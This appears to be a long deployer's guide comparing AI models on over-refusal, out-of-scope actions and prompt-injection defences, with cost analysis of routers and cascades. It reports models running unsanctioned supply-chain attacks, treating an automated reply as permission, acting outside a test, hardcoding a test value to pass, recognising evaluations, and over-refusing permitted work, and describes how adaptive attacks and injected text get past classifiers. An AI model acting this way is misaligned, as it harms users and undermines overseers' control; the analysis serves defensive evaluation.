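Sonnet 5 failed on about one permitted request in twelve. Compared with Opus 5, it refused 3 percentage points more of the malicious requests but did 8 points worse on permitted ones. Anthropic had reported a similar trade-off when it released Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

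If Sonnet 5 failed on the same requests every time, it failed on only about five of the 61. The result matters to a company whose coding agent repairs security flaws, but it is little evidence of how Sonnet 5 would handle contracts or refunds.

The same model's refusal rate can also differ by subject. Opus 5 completed nearly all the permitted security requests, but when AISI asked it to help with AI safety research, it partly refused in 11.1% of cases. Opus 4.8 did so in 9.4% and Mythos 5 in 7.2%. A deployer therefore has to collect legitimate requests that look suspicious from its own field. For the refund agent, these might include a customer's request for a refund to a different card because the old one has expired.

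The provider's safeguards can also change the result. Anthropic's safeguards can end a conversation with Opus 5 or pass the request to Opus 4.8, which scored slightly worse on several behavioural measures. The deployer should therefore run these tests through the same interface its agent will use.

### Does a more capable model overreach more?

The best evidence that it does comes from a simulation AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's release, but OpenAI's test of the same model gave the opposite ranking.

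| Model | AISI: runs with a completed attack outside the permitted scope | OpenAI: cases where the model went beyond its authorised targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's simulation, in which the models carried out a security test. AISI counted the runs in which they completed a supply chain attack, which means inserting harmful code into software that other people use. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The simulation involved no real systems.

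The difference between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. A gap that large would be unlikely if both models attacked at the same underlying rate.

A model needs skill as well as willingness to complete an attack, so a rising rate could partly reflect greater ability. But Astra also carried out more unsanctioned attack activity in general, which suggests that ability doesn't fully explain the rise.

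The result also depends on the test conditions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Some of Astra's attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to refuse. However, Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems. A deployer whose agent runs unattended should test cases where the agent asks for permission and gets no clear answer.

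Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. A refund agent will not have a security assignment or a record of failed attacks to continue, so the 29.2% figure does not predict how it will behave.

In the other test, which ran without production safeguards, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the intended scope. It designed the test using lessons from the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra's perfect score may mean that OpenAI fixed this failure without fixing related ones. Similarly, Astra's resistance to prompt injection improved far more against OpenAI's own attacker than against outside attacks.

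Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for omitting independent findings that were in the system card. AISI's result is reason enough for a deployer not to rely on the 0%.

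OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes this to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. The article gives no test results, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI was worried, but it doesn't show how often the model overreached.

Anthropic's results suggest that greater capability does not necessarily bring more overreach. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 and had better overall alignment scores than both. Sonnet 5 scored worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models of its time. AISI also found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating across developers, and concludes that training methods have a large effect on this behaviour.

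An incident at AISI makes the Anthropic scores less reassuring. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs, when agents took unsanctioned actions outside the test. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5 and a few from Sol, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. He considers the incident unsurprising because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their cyber classifiers. Those conditions explain how the actions were possible, but not why Mythos 5 took most of them. Anthropic had scored Mythos 5 slightly better than Opus 5 at obeying explicit limits, so a good score on that measure does not rule out serious overreach in a different setting.

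A stronger model can do more harm when it overreaches, although the evidence does not show that stronger models generally overreach more often. AISI argues, for example, that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect, even if it cheats no more often.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) shows how quickly the potential for harm is growing. In a test that AISI reported in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had asked for the attack, so this was not overreach, and the network had no human defenders. The article gives no rate of out-of-scope actions for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company considering that model should therefore run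 its own tests for overreach rather than assume that either of its predecessor's results still applies.

### What a clean result leaves open

If a model completes 200 test runs without overreaching, it could still overreach in as many as 1.5% of runs (3 divided by 200, the upper limit at 95% confidence). A company would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

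Anthropic's search of its records shows how rare the worst events can be. After its models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe. All four occurred in tests from one outside partner, where the models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet.

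This suggests that serious failures happen mostly in unusual conditions. A few dozen tests with an expired login, a missing file or an instruction that contradicts the system may reveal more than another thousand routine conversations.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than earlier Claude models did, although Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour. Opus 5 mentioned this less often, but it may have recognised tests without saying so. When AISI showed Opus 5 pairs of real sessions and artificial copies and asked which was which, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

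AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra simulation to be that a model may recognise it as a simulation, which could bias the result in either direction. The model might attack more freely because nobody can come to harm, or behave better because someone is probably watching. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to hide it.

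A deployer can reduce this problem by building its tests from real sessions and comparing the results with the agent's logs after launch. Live use also provides a larger sample than a test can. At 2,000 conversations a day, the refund agent will reach 30,000 in 15 days, so the retailer should check every refund against the customer's request for at least that long.

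## Defences outside the model, and whether they make up for a weaker one

Even the most resistant models let some attacks through, so deployers add defences around them. Several papers from 2026 report attack success at or near zero for every model tested behind the same defence. Where the scaffold makes a harm impossible, a company can buy a cheap model without losing protection against that harm. Where attacks can still get through, the weaker model usually remains more exposed. The strictest defences also stop the agent from doing much of its legitimate work.

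### How the defences work

Suppose again that the timber supplier's email hides a line telling the furniture shop's assistant to send ten messages to an outside address.

| Defence | What happens in the shop | What has to recognise the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | a separate check reads the email first and blocks it | the classifier |
| Marking untrusted text | the email reaches the model between markers that label it as data | the base model |
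| Output classifier | a separate check reads the proposed reply and blocks it | the classifier |
| Limited permissions | the reply tool rejects every address that is not on a list | nothing |
| Human approval | the manager sees the proposed reply and refuses it | a person |
| Actions fixed in advance | the plan allows one reply, to the supplier, and the scaffold rejects any other | nothing |

A classifier can be a list of suspicious phrases, a small trained network or a language model with a prompt. It gives each text a score, and the scaffold blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that runs quick pattern-matching scripts first and sends whatever they miss to a language model. The scripts alone caught between 3% and 48% of the attacks in four test sets. The complete classifier caught 82% to 100% and wrongly flagged 3.2%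 of harmless texts. Each inspection took about two to five seconds, depending on the test, a delay that customers of a refund agent would notice.

By default, CAITLYN lets a text through if its classifier crashes or times out. It also checks only the beginning and end of very large inputs, so it could miss an instruction in the middle of a long file.

Marking untrusted text works only if the base model respects the markers. Liang and colleagues tested a version that adds an instruction to treat marked text as data. It cut attack success from 8.0% to zero in the PI scaffold, but only from 16.8% to 13.6% in OpenCode. The OpenCode result is more relevant because the attacks there arrived through a real tool, while in PI the researchers had to paste them into the prompt.

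Limits on permissions apply whatever the model outputs. Besides sandboxes and restricted tools, the Frontier Model Forum describes a "logged out" mode, in which an agent acts without the user's credentials, and a check that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not publicly indexed. Without that check, an attacker can have the agent put stolen data into the address. These limits protect only the routes they cover. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, stopped its agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but the agent still sent unauthorised messages through its chat channel, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

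Human approval works only if the person reads the request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through approvals create an illusion of oversight. The shop's manager is more likely to notice a request to send ten messages to an unknown address than a request to use the reply tool.

CaMeL is a leading example of a design that fixes the permitted actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the shop it would work like this:

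1. The manager's request becomes a short program in a restricted, Python-like language. The program finds the supplier's email and the order confirmation, then sends one reply. No email has been opened yet.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source. If a step has to pick the order number out of an email, a model call without tools can do it, and the result keeps the label "from an email".
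3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies. One policy might be that a recipient's address must come from the address book.

The hidden line could corrupt a value, such as the order number, but it could not add a second reply. The interpreter enforces that limit, so it holds even if no one spots the attack.

A fixed program cannot easily handle a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that lets the agent revise its plan, but checks each proposed action against rules and verified facts and marks it as ready, waiting or forbidden. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email supplies the attacker's address with a claim that it is already verified. The rules require a verified recipient, and the email's own claim does not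 count as verification, so the action waits. The agent then looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, so the scaffold forbids the original action.

These designs still need a competent model to turn a request into workable steps. Some defences also let the agent's model decide what to allow, and the CapLite tests of small open-weight models found that such defences inherit the model's mistakes.

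### Changing the model behind the same defence

Xiong and colleagues tested the SecureGARD defence with five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. No attack succeeded with any of the models, but the share of tasks completed without an attack ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%. They conclude that the defence provides most of the security and the model determines how much work gets done.

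| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | GPT-4o-mini: utility without attack | Qwen3.8-Flash: attack success | Qwen3.8-Flash: utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.3% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 87.3% |
| Tool Filter (restricts the tools available) | 9.0% | 59.5% | 0.8% | 53.1% |
| Progent (enforces permission rules) | 10.3% | 45.3% | 2.5% | 67.3% |
| DRIFT (checks actions and isolates injected text) | 2.3% | 57.3% | 0.4% | 65.7% |
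| CaMeL | 0.7% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 29.1% |
| SecureGARD | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

The stronger defences, CaMeL and SecureGARD, made up for the weaker model, leaving GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash almost equally safe. With the weaker defences, Tool Filter and Progent, attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded more often than attacks on Qwen3.8-Flash with no defence.

Most of the defences also reduced the better model's advantage at ordinary work. Without a defence, Qwen completed 20 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-4o-mini. Its lead fell to under 3 points with SecureGARD, and it was slightly behind with CaMeL, but it led by 22 points with Progent. A company that plans to use a strict defence should therefore compare candidate models with that defence in place, because a more expensive model may no longer be worth its price.

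Liang and colleagues tested nine models on 240 attacks, using the OpenCode scaffold with CAITLYN. Utility in their table is the share of cases that the agent completed safely. The last column is the cost per case divided by that share.

| Model | Attack success | Utility | Cost per case | Cost per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 60.4% | $0.0530 | $0.088 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.4% | 59.2% | $0.0074 | $0.013 |
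| Kimi K3 | 1.7% | 59.2% | $0.0063 | $0.011 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 55.4% | $0.0844 | $0.152 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.3% | 49.2% | $0.0002 | $0.0004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 45.8% | $0.0090 | $0.020 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | $0.0035 | $0.009 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.0% | 27.9% | $0.0007 | $0.003 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.4% | 25.8% | $0.0105 | $0.041 |

The CAITLYN paper advises deployers to choose a model by its utility and cost, because CAITLYN protects all nine models about equally well. On these figures, Gemini 3.7 Flash would be a better buy than Sol. It completed three fewer of the 240 cases, a difference that could easily be chance, and cost about a seventh as much.

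The experiment supports that advice less strongly than the table suggests. Each model ran both the agent and CAITLYN's language-model classifier, so the defence changed along with the agent. Liang and colleagues do not report how the nine models performed without CAITLYN, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from it. They attribute the low utility of MiniMax and Qwen to the models' ability, but too much blocking could also cause it. Every test case contained an attack, so the utility figures may not predict performance on ordinary work. DeepSeek V4 Flash let through eight attacks, while five other models let through none. That difference is probably real and would matter to a company under frequent attack.

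Pirch and colleagues treat the language model like a user in operating system security, where the system has to stay secure even if a user does something foolish. They tried 16 attacks on four assistants, mostly requests from another chat user or instructions in an add-on skill, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. They repeated the tests with other models in two of the assistants, OpenClaw and IronClaw. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a security-focused alternative that runs many of its tools in a sandbox, and only 12 of the 16 attacks apply to it.

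| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw (of 16) | Successful attacks on IronClaw (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial share of the attacks. This fits IronClaw, whose protections stopped the same five attacks with every model. Where it had no protection, nearly every model carried out the attack. But in OpenClaw the model appears to matter a great deal, since GPT-5.5 stopped 11 attacks that succeeded with Qwen.

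However, GPT-5.5's lead in OpenClaw may be fragile. Pirch and colleagues adapted some prompts to the newer models in IronClaw but had no budget left to do the same in OpenClaw. Five attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted in OpenClaw succeeded against it in IronClaw, including one that changed the agent's own configuration and one that sent unauthorised messages. The refusals in OpenClaw are therefore probably better evidence of how the attacks were worded than of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

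### What a result of 0% leaves out

None of the 477 attacks on SecureGARD with GPT-4o-mini succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.6% (3 divided by 477). Each of CAITLYN's zero success rates comes from 240 attacks and is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.25%. These limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

How a benchmark scores attacks also matters. Xiong and colleagues traced the 477 attacked runs and found that in 38 the agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal, and in 26 it carried one out. The benchmark counted none of these as a successful attack, because the action did not complete the attacker's goal. A company might disagree if the action was, say, a payment for the wrong amount.

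Much of SecureGARD's protection may come from cleaning incoming text before the model reads it. In the trace, the defence altered text in 421 of the runs, while its rules rejected or delayed actions in only 13. When the researchers removed the rule that ties every change to the user's request, attack success rose to just 1.7%, compared with 27.3% with no defence. An attacker could look for wording that survives the cleaning.

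SecureGARD's AgentDojo results also seem to include tasks that its rules came from. It learned part of its rules from 40% of the benchmark's tasks, and its repeated test runs used 97 tasks, which is the size of the whole benchmark. The zeros on two other benchmarks do not have this problem, because the researchers used the rules there unchanged.

#### Attackers who adapt

The tests of SecureGARD used the benchmarks' standard attacks, which were not designed to beat it. Real attackers can study a defence before they attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) and prompt injections. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

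Liang and colleagues tested their own defence, CAITLYN, by letting an automated attacker rewrite 113 attacks it had blocked. The attacker could read the four newest detection rules and had five tries per attack, learning after each only whether the text had passed. Fifty of the attacks could not get through because they needed a fixed string that the rules recognised. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 (60%) past the classifier.

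The researchers then gave those 38 texts back to CAITLYN, which wrote new rules and caught all of them, but false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The attacker did not get to try again against the new rules. A deployer that relies on a classifier should expect to keep updating it and should check after each update how much legitimate work it blocks.

#### Harm within the permitted range

Some attacks contain no suspicious instruction. Liang and colleagues collected 200 cases in which the attacker plants false information, such as an altered contact record for a vendor or a download address that leads to the attacker's server. In one case, a file lists a company's real security contact, but a later status field gives the attacker's address as the new one. The agent then does what its user asked, but uses the wrong address.

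These attacks succeeded between 72.5% and 80% of the time in three scaffolds, whichever existing defence was running. After CAITLYN added four rules based on the cases it had missed, the rate fell to about 39%. Part of that improvement probably comes from fitting the rules to the test cases. In a separate experiment that held back half the cases, detection of the unseen ones rose only from 16% to 30%.

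A design like CaMeL can stop the agent from using an address that came from a file, if the deployer has written a policy forbidding it. It cannot determine whether a plausible value from an approved source is true. It also does not help when the task requires the policy to allow the value, as when a supplier really has moved.

#### Work the agent can no longer do

A defence that blocks everything also scores 0% on attack success. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent meets unfamiliar tools and the situation changes as it works, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with either model. SecureGARD did better, but with no attack under way it still lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's utility from 73.3% to 26.7%. The loss was smaller on AgentDojo, so a deployer cannot use a benchmark with simpler tasks to predict how much utility a defence will remove on harder ones.

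Classifiers also cause some damage of this kind, but less. CAITLYN blocked none of the harmless cases in AgentDojo, but it blocked 13% to 19% of them (four to six out of 31) on another benchmark, where users answer the agent's questions in the middle of a task. That sample is small, but a customer service agent has many conversations of this sort.

### What provider safeguards add to the same model

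Anthropic tested four Claude models with and without its safeguards. In coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The figures are success rates per attempt, with thinking on.

| Model | Coding: alone → with probes | Computer use: alone → with probes | Browser: alone → with auto mode |
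|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |

In this test, auto mode almost completely made up for the weaker models, and even Mythos 5 became as safe as Sonnet 5. An attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier, which Anthropic designed to fail independently. If they do, and each misses 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both. But wording that gets past one may also get past the other. Real attackers can practise against auto mode by using the products that include it, so the result is less reassuring if the people who wrote the test's attacks could not.

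Probes alone did not make up for a weaker model. In coding, Opus 4.8 with probes was still nearly four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5 without them, and in computer use it was more than nine times as easy. The probes stopped roughly the same proportion of coding attacks on both models, so Opus 4.8 went only from about 13 times as easy to hijack as Opus 5 to about 12 times when both had probes. A deployer should expect the same of any filter that stops a similar share of attacks on each model. If it stops 70%, a model that is ten times as vulnerable as another remains ten times as vulnerable, although the absolute difference is smaller.

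Earlier results from Anthropic fit this pattern. Without safeguards, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each browser environment succeeded 12.0% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. Anthropic's older safeguards hardly helped, lowering the rates to 11.1% and 7.6%, but its improved ones lowered them to 2.4% and 1.4%. Haiku with the improved safeguards was therefore much safer than Opus with none, though Haiku with the older safeguards was not. Haiku's rate was about 1.5 to 1.7 times Opus's in all three cases.

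Repeated attempts can also get an attack past a filter. When attackers had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards lowered their chance of succeeding at least once only from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. A limit on what the agent can do would not have weakened with more attempts.

### How far limits can go in the three agents

The document classifier can only write labels, so it needs few further limits. The company with the coding agent can keep access keys where the agent cannot read them, as NemoClaw does with its credentials, and allow connections only to the package registry and a few documentation sites. These defences don't rely on the model, and they leave a hijacked agent with no keys to leak and few places to send the source code. The agent could still add a harmful line to a bug fix, because it has to be able to edit code. A reviewer would need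 to catch such lines, and there would be more of them if the model were easier to hijack.

Most of the harm the refund agent could do lies within its permissions. Ordinary software can check that the order exists, belongs to the logged-in customer and has not already been refunded, and the £200 limit caps each loss. But no database records whether a vase arrived broken, so the model or a person has to judge the customer's story. The retailer should test its candidate models with these checks running, using attacks that ask for refunds the checks would allow.

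## Using several models in one agent

A deployer can use different models for different tasks within one agent. The retailer could send simple refund requests to Haiku and disputed ones to Opus. The saving depends on how well the software can tell the two kinds of request apart, and each added model gives attackers another target.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Router | a small program predicts how well each model would do and picks one |
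| Cascade | a cheap model tries first, and a check passes doubtful cases to a strong one |
| Planner and workers | a strong model divides up the task, and cheap models carry out the parts |
| Fallback | a second model takes over when a safeguard blocks the first or its provider is down |

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, give the usual rule for a router. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the predicted chances that the cheap and the strong model will succeed, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ their costs. The router picks the cheap model if

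*p*₁ − λ*c*₁ > *p*₂ − λ*c*₂,

where λ converts dollars into chances of success. If a failure costs *r* dollars, the right value of λ is 1 ÷ *r*. For example, suppose a failure costs $20, so λ is 0.05, and the models cost $0.10 and $0.60. On a task where they have an 80% and a 92% chance, the strong model wins by 0.89 to 0.795. On an easy task, where the chances are 97% and 98%, the cheap model wins by 0.965 to 0.95.

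A router can choose a model once for the whole task, once for each subtask, as *RSI-Router* (2026) does, or before every call. *AgentRouter* (2026) points out that when the router chooses before every call, a weak model's poor work stays in the context and can lower the quality of later steps, even if a strong model performs them.

A router that sees only the request may also misjudge its difficulty, because the same bug report can describe a typo or a fault that runs through several modules. Son and colleagues therefore use a cascade:

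1. The cheap model works on the bug for a few steps (three in the main tests). If it submits a repair in that time, the cascade accepts it.
2. Otherwise, a small model trained on earlier runs reads the steps so far and estimates the chance that the cheap model will succeed.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. If not, the strong model starts again from the original bug report.

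The strong model starts again because reading the cheap model's reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes. Son and colleagues prove that seeing the cheap model's early steps never makes the best possible routing decision worse. The proof does not account for the cost of those steps, which the deployer pays even when the strong model discards them.

As with retries, a failed first attempt must do no damage, so the refund agent would have to prepare each refund and pay it only after it passes the check.

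### When a cascade saves money

Suppose the cheap model costs $0.10 a task and the strong one $0.60. The cheap model attempts every task, and a check that costs almost nothing sends 30% of them to the strong model. The mean cost is $0.10 + 0.30 × $0.60 = $0.28 a task, 53% less than using the strong model for everything. Ignoring the cost of mistakes, the cascade saves money as long as it sends no more than 83% of tasks to the strong model.

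But the check will accept some of the cheap model's confident wrong answers. Suppose, as in the earlier repair example, that the cheap model succeeds on 80% of tasks and the strong one on 92%. Out of 100 tasks, the cheap model gets 20 wrong. If the check sends 30 tasks to the strong model, including 14 of those mistakes, it accepts the other six mistakes.

The strong model gets six of the 30 difficult tasks wrong and would have got two of the other 70 wrong, so it would make eight mistakes on its own, compared with 12 for the cascade. The table adds the cost of these mistakes to the cost of running the models.

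| Average cost of a mistake | Cheap model alone | Cascade | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0.68 |
| $5 | $1.10 | $0.88 | $1.00 |
| $8 | $1.70 | $1.24 | $1.24 |
| $20 | $4.10 | $2.68 | $2.20 |

The cascade is the cheapest of the three options only when a mistake costs between $2.25 and $8. Below $2.25, the cheap model alone is the best choice. At $8, the cascade's four extra mistakes per 100 tasks cancel out the $0.32 it saves per task. A better check would widen the range. If it accepted three mistakes instead of six and still passed 30 tasks on, the upper limit would rise to $32.

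Confident errors are easy to miss when the cheap model can influence the check. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) describes a coding task he designed so that an honest attempt would fail the test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent wrote the expected value into the code and the test passed. A cascade that relied on the test would have accepted all ten. This was one engineer's experiment with a single family of models, so it doesn't give a rate for cheap models in general.

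### Savings in experiments with agents

Most routers are designed for single questions, but several studies from 2026 test them in agents. *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) trains a router to choose among six models before every call. The router uses the history so far to estimate how the whole task will end with each model. The paper tests it on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory with scores from −100 to 100, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult academic questions that the agents answer with search and code tools. It compares the router with AvengersPro, which chooses one model per task, and with the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models.

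| Set-up | ScienceWorld score | Total cost | HLE accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for every call | 48.4 | $13.90 | 25.1% | $61.80 |
| AvengersPro | 36.8 | $4.10 | 23.7% | $47.50 |
| MTRouter | 53.8 | $5.70 | 26.0% | $35.00 |
| random model for every call | 21.7 | $3.90 | 20.0% | $16.90 |
| OpenRouter | −26.4 | $3.00 | 18.3% | $138.50 |

MTRouter cut costs by 59% and 43% with no loss of accuracy, although its lead on HLE is within the normal variation between runs. AvengersPro saved more on ScienceWorld but lost almost 12 points. OpenRouter's system relied too heavily on small models in ScienceWorld, and on HLE it cost more than twice as much as GPT-5 and was less accurate. The comparison isn't exact because OpenRouter's system chose from a different and larger set of models, but the result shows that a ready-made router can perform worse than a single model.

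Collecting MTRouter's training data cost about $1,620, while the router saved about $35 in total across the two tests. A company would have to run about 46 times as much work as in those tests to recover that cost.

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router trained to pick the cheapest of eight models likely to get the next tool call right. With the router, 78.3% of calls were correct, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, at 59% lower cost. The router can also select no model when none is likely to succeed. Most of the tests scored each call separately, so they don't establish how many complete tasks would succeed. On a smaller set of tasks that the agents ran to the end, the router beat every individual model except GPT-5.4, which cost 3.8 times as much.

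AgentRouter reports the largest saving, 72%, while keeping 97.3% of the strongest model's quality. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) notes that AgentRouter's tasks took only 4 to 12 steps and that it saved least on writing code.

Son and colleagues tested their cascade on software repairs, with Gemini 3 Pro as the strong model. They scored it on a scale where 1 means the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the cascade scored 0.78, compared with about 0.63 for a version given only the bug report. At some thresholds, the cascade fixed more bugs than Gemini alone, because each model could fix some that the other could not. But a deployer has to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

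### Switching models in the middle of a task

Caching may reduce these savings. A model can't use another model's cache, so a new model has to process the whole context at its full input price. For a one-step switch to save money on input, the new model's input price must be lower than the old model's price for *cached* input.

Suppose the coding agent has built up a context of 50,000 tokens with Opus 5.5. At Anthropic's prices, Opus can read that context from the cache for 1 cent. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token, but its first read of the context would cost 10 cents, and it would save only half a cent on 500 tokens of output. Reading the context with Haiku 5.5 would cost half a cent, so switching to Haiku could still save money.

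Kumar and Pandey examined 600 runs of coding agents, with a median length of 60 to 134 steps depending on the model and scaffold. In their simulation, 98.6% of the input came from the cache, and ignoring this made the runs look about seven times as expensive as they were. If caching worked only 75% as well, the costs would still look 2.4 times too high. They list AgentRouter, SWE-Router and MTRouter among the studies that ignore caching, so those studies may overstate the savings for long tasks.

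The prices in the MTRouter study support this concern. GPT-5's cached input costs about $0.125 per million tokens. New input costs between $0.20 and $0.39 for three of the five cheaper models in the study (DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2), so reading the context during a brief switch to any of them would cost more than staying with GPT-5. MTRouter reduces the problem by switching rarely, about five times in a successful ScienceWorld run, compared with about 20 for a competing router.

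Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that choosing a model at every turn was still the best policy when they included caching. Favouring the model already in use cost 7.3% more at similar accuracy, and choosing only at the first turn lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The results probably differ because of the length of the work. In Agarwal's study, the average call to the best single model cost less than a cent, so switching models lost little cached context.

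Switching also takes time. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) estimates that separate models spend 31–54% more time processing input than a single model if they reprocess the whole prompt after every switch. If each model keeps its own cache and processes only the new input, the increase is 7.5–18%. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) therefore includes a router that tracks how much of the prompt is still cached for each model, even if the agent last used that model several turns ago. If the cache lasts five minutes, this helps only when the agent returns to the model within that time.

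For a long task, it is usually simpler to choose a model at the start and keep it. A deployer can use a cheap model for part of the work by giving that model a separate, short prompt, which leaves the main model's cache intact.

### A strong planner with cheap workers

The planner usually affects the result more than the workers do. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on 84 office, banking, chat and travel tasks. With GPT-5 as the planner, the system completed about 87% of tasks with GPT-5 nano as the worker and 85% with the larger GPT-5 mini, a difference well within the margin of error. With GPT-5 mini as the planner and nano as the worker, it completed 82%.

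The effect was larger with Google's models. With a weak worker, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system completed only about 50% of tasks, even when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning. When Gemini 2.0 Flash did the planning, the system completed only about 30%, and a better worker didn't help. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Mane divides the work into judgment and labour. A step is labour if someone can write the test for a correct result before the step runs, and cheap models should get only those steps. In his own work, a model with 27 billion parameters came close to a frontier model at making code changes that he had already specified. He advises having the strong model review only the finished change and its specification, because otherwise it has to read everything the cheap model read and the saving is lost. A cheap model can also create more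 work for an expensive one, as the cheaper document reader did in the invoice study.

Kumar and Pandey give a rule for when a worker should summarise a tool result for the main model. Ignoring the length of the summary, summarising saves money if the number of remaining steps is greater than the worker's input price divided by the main model's cached price. With Opus 5.5 as the main model, the threshold is half a step for Haiku 5.5 and ten steps for Sonnet 5.5. The rule is somewhat too strict because it leaves out the money saved when the main model doesn't read the original text at full price.

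The possible saving is modest, since half the tool results in the researchers' coding runs were shorter than about 300 tokens. Having a worker model summarize nearly all the results cut costs by 11–19%, but truncating them without a model saved just as much. The researchers measured only cost, so the summaries may have preserved more useful information than the truncated text.

### Attacks that pass between models

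Reading accounts for most of an agent's tokens, so giving that job to the cheapest model saves the most money. But attackers hide their instructions in the web pages and emails that this model would read. In the Gray Swan tests, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded more than twice as often against Luna, the lowest tier of GPT-5.6, as against Sol, the highest. A company that moved its web reading from Sol to Luna would make the first step of an attack easier. In Mane's small test, a cheap model followed an instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20.

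A planner that resists injected instructions can't protect an agent by itself if another model reads the outside data. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) explains why using Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in such data. That training assumes the model reads the data itself, but a planner that receives only another model's result never sees the original.

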